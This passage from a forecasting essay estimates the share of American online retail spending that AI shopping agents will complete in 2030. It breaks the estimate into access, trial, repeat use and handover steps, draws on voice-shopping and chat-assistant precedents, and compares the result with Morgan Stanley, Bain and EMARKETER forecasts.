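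Online shopping has produced a little evidence for each side. OpenAI and Google designed protocols that let a shop's computer deal directly with an agent, but shops have to do technical work to support them. Muse, Grok and some other agents don't need that work because they use the shop's ordinary web pages, as a person would. According to Forter, these agents' share of agent orders rose from 15 percent in the second week of September 2026 to 80 percent in the last week of November. More capable software had made much of the shops' technical work unnecessary within three months.

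But retailers can still refuse to deal with AI agents. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Walmart, by contrast, let customers use Meta's Muse to find its Black Friday deals, as PYMNTS reported in *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). Amazon's policy follows from its commercial interests, and better agents won't change it.

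Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that it is close. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence about the agents of mid-2026 but weaker evidence about those of 2028, given how often forecasters have recently underestimated AI. Neither side can point to a past technology that did the work of spreading itself, so the disagreement will probably last until researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up its own development.

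### Fixing a question about 2030

One way to turn these arguments into a number is to estimate what share of American online retail spending AI agents will complete in 2030.

An agent completes a purchase if it places the order and submits the payment, even if the customer approved the order first. Forter uses almost the same definition. Both shops' own agents and independent agents count. A purchase doesn't count if AI only recommended the product or supplied a link, nor does a subscription that sends the same coffee every month.

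The natural source for total spending is the US Census Bureau's estimate of online retail sales, which leaves out travel and restaurant meals. No official body counts orders placed by agents, but a forecaster could agree in advance to use the median of the 2030 figures that Forter, Stripe and similar companies publish for agents' share of spending on physical goods. That median is likely to be somewhat too low, because these companies can miss agents that use a shop's ordinary pages and look like customers.

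AI agents now account for well under 1 percent of online spending. Stripe's $20 million of agent orders is 0.05 percent of the $40 billion in total payments it handled over the same weekend in 2025. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts agents at 0.4 percent of online transactions and 0.2 percent of their value. Those two figures don't fit Forter's order sizes, since 0.4 percent of transactions should be about 0.9 percent of the value if the average agent order is more than twice as large as other orders. The numbers probably come from different sets of shops. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is between 0.05 and 0.2 percent of spending.

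Extrapolating the recent growth would give an implausible forecast. Agent orders on Forter's network rose 16-fold in the 90 days to 29 November, mostly after Muse appeared. Two more rises of that size would take agents from 0.2 percent of spending to 51 percent by the end of May 2027.

### Two reference classes

It is easier to judge the final share by breaking it into four steps:

share of spending = access × trial × repeat use × handover

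Access is the share of online spending that takes place at shops where an agent can order. Trial is the share of shoppers who will have let an agent buy something. Repeat use is the share of those people who will still be buying through agents in 2030, and handover is the share of their spending at the shops counted in access that they leave to agents. Both trial and repeat use are weighted by how much each shopper spends.

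Voice shopping and chat assistants provide rough past values for each step, though the chat figures need some adjusting because chat assistants don't usually pay for anything. The best substitute for the last step is the share of work that people give to AI. At the end of 2025, 41 percent of workers used AI and it helped with 5.7 percent of work tasks, so the average user had its help with about 14 percent of their tasks.

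| Step | Voice shopping | Chat assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 46% of homes had a speaker | Nearly everyone with a phone (100%) |
| Trial | 2% in Amazon's leaked records, 26% in a survey | 62% of working-age adults |
| Repeat use | 10% of buyers bought again | 25% of users use it daily |
| Handover | 18% ($300 of $1,700 spent on Amazon) | 14% of users' work tasks |
| Result | 0.02% to 0.2% | 2.2% |

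Agents' share in 2030 will be about the same as now or lower if they follow the path of voice shopping, and about 2 percent if they follow that of chat assistants. Daily use is a strict test for shopping because few people shop every day. Without the repeat-use step, the estimate based on chat assistants would be nearly 9 percent.

### Working out the answer

The ranges below are judgments, and others could reasonably choose different ones. Each is meant to have a one-in-ten chance of being too high and a one-in-ten chance of being too low.

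| Step | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 60% | 75% | 95% | 1.1% to 1.7% |
| Trial | 15% | 30% | 60% | 0.7% to 2.7% |
| Repeat use | 20% | 40% | 80% | 0.7% to 2.7% |
| Handover | 5% | 15% | 45% | 0.5% to 4.1% |

Access depends mostly on Amazon, which takes roughly 40 percent of American online retail spending. The low figure applies if Amazon keeps blocking outside agents and few of its customers have an Amazon agent that can buy for them. The high figure applies if almost every large shop accepts some agent.

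The middle figure for trial is a little above the 23 percent of adults who now trust AI with transactions. The high figure matches how widely chat assistants have spread. The low figure allows for people who say they trust an agent but never use one to buy anything.

Even the low figure for repeat use is twice the rate at which Alexa's first voice buyers came back, because agents can show pictures, compare prices and correct their mistakes.

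Handover is the hardest step to judge. Someone who lets an agent reorder printer ink may still want to choose their own clothes. PYMNTS's *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (2026) describes shoppers who research with AI but make the purchase themselves. But people who already use agents don't restrict them to cheap goods. Only 26 percent of agent orders on Forter's network are for less than $50, and the average order for physical goods is $249. These early users are probably richer than most shoppers, so the middle figure is 15 percent, close to both reference classes.

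Multiplying the middle figures gives:

0.75 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.0135, or about 1.4 percent

That would be about $26 billion, or $200 per household, if Americans spend $1.9 trillion online in 2030. Agents' share would have to grow 7- to 27-fold from today's level.

Multiplying all the low figures gives 0.09 percent, and multiplying all the high ones gives 21 percent, but the steps are unlikely to all fall at the same extreme. If they varied independently, there would be an 80 percent chance of a result between 0.3 and 6 percent. The steps are probably correlated, because more people would try a more reliable agent, keep using it and trust it with more of their spending. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between those three steps widens the range to roughly 0.2 to 10 percent.

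The result depends most on handover, the share of their shopping that regular users let agents do. Changing handover from its low to its high value multiplies the result by nine, compared with four for either trial or repeat use and 1.6 for access. Muse's downloads are some evidence about trial, and the dispute between Amazon and the makers of agents is about access, but neither shows how much shopping regular users will hand over.

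### Comparison with the published forecasts

Morgan Stanley's main forecast of 10 percent is about seven times the middle estimate, and the ranges above imply roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching it. Its optimistic forecast of 20 percent requires almost every step to come out at its high value. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development might choose those values, since people would be more willing to rely on much better agents. Even then, AI would have to change how people like to shop within four years.

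Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) puts agents at 15 to 25 percent of American online sales, or $300 billion to $500 billion. This counts purchases that agents "initiated, influenced, or completed", but not shopping in which AI only helped with search. Bain ends with a much bolder prediction, that AI will complete up to a quarter of transactions. Even the four high values add up to less than a quarter. Bain could easily be right on the wider definition, because AI already influences a great deal of shopping. PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026) reports that 48 percent of online shoppers used AI before buying in July 2026.

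The forecast in EMARKETER's *How End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Affect Ecommerce Sales* depends on whether consumer trust reaches an "inflection point". As with IHS's two forecasts for smart glasses, the condition is useful only if it comes with a probability.

A cruder check is to correct Morgan Stanley's 10 percent forecast by the errors in past forecasts. OC&C overestimated voice shopping by a factor of at least six, and dividing by six gives 1.7 percent. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low, at 0.53 to 0.9 times the actual figures, and dividing by those ratios gives 11 to 19 percent. The choice of precedent changes the answer about as much as moving across the whole range for handover does.

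Stripe, Meta or a large bank could narrow that range long before 2030 by tracking the customers whose agents placed an order in November 2026 and publishing what share of their online spending went through an agent a year later. If the share is still below 5 percent among these early adopters, Morgan Stanley's forecast will be very hard to reach.
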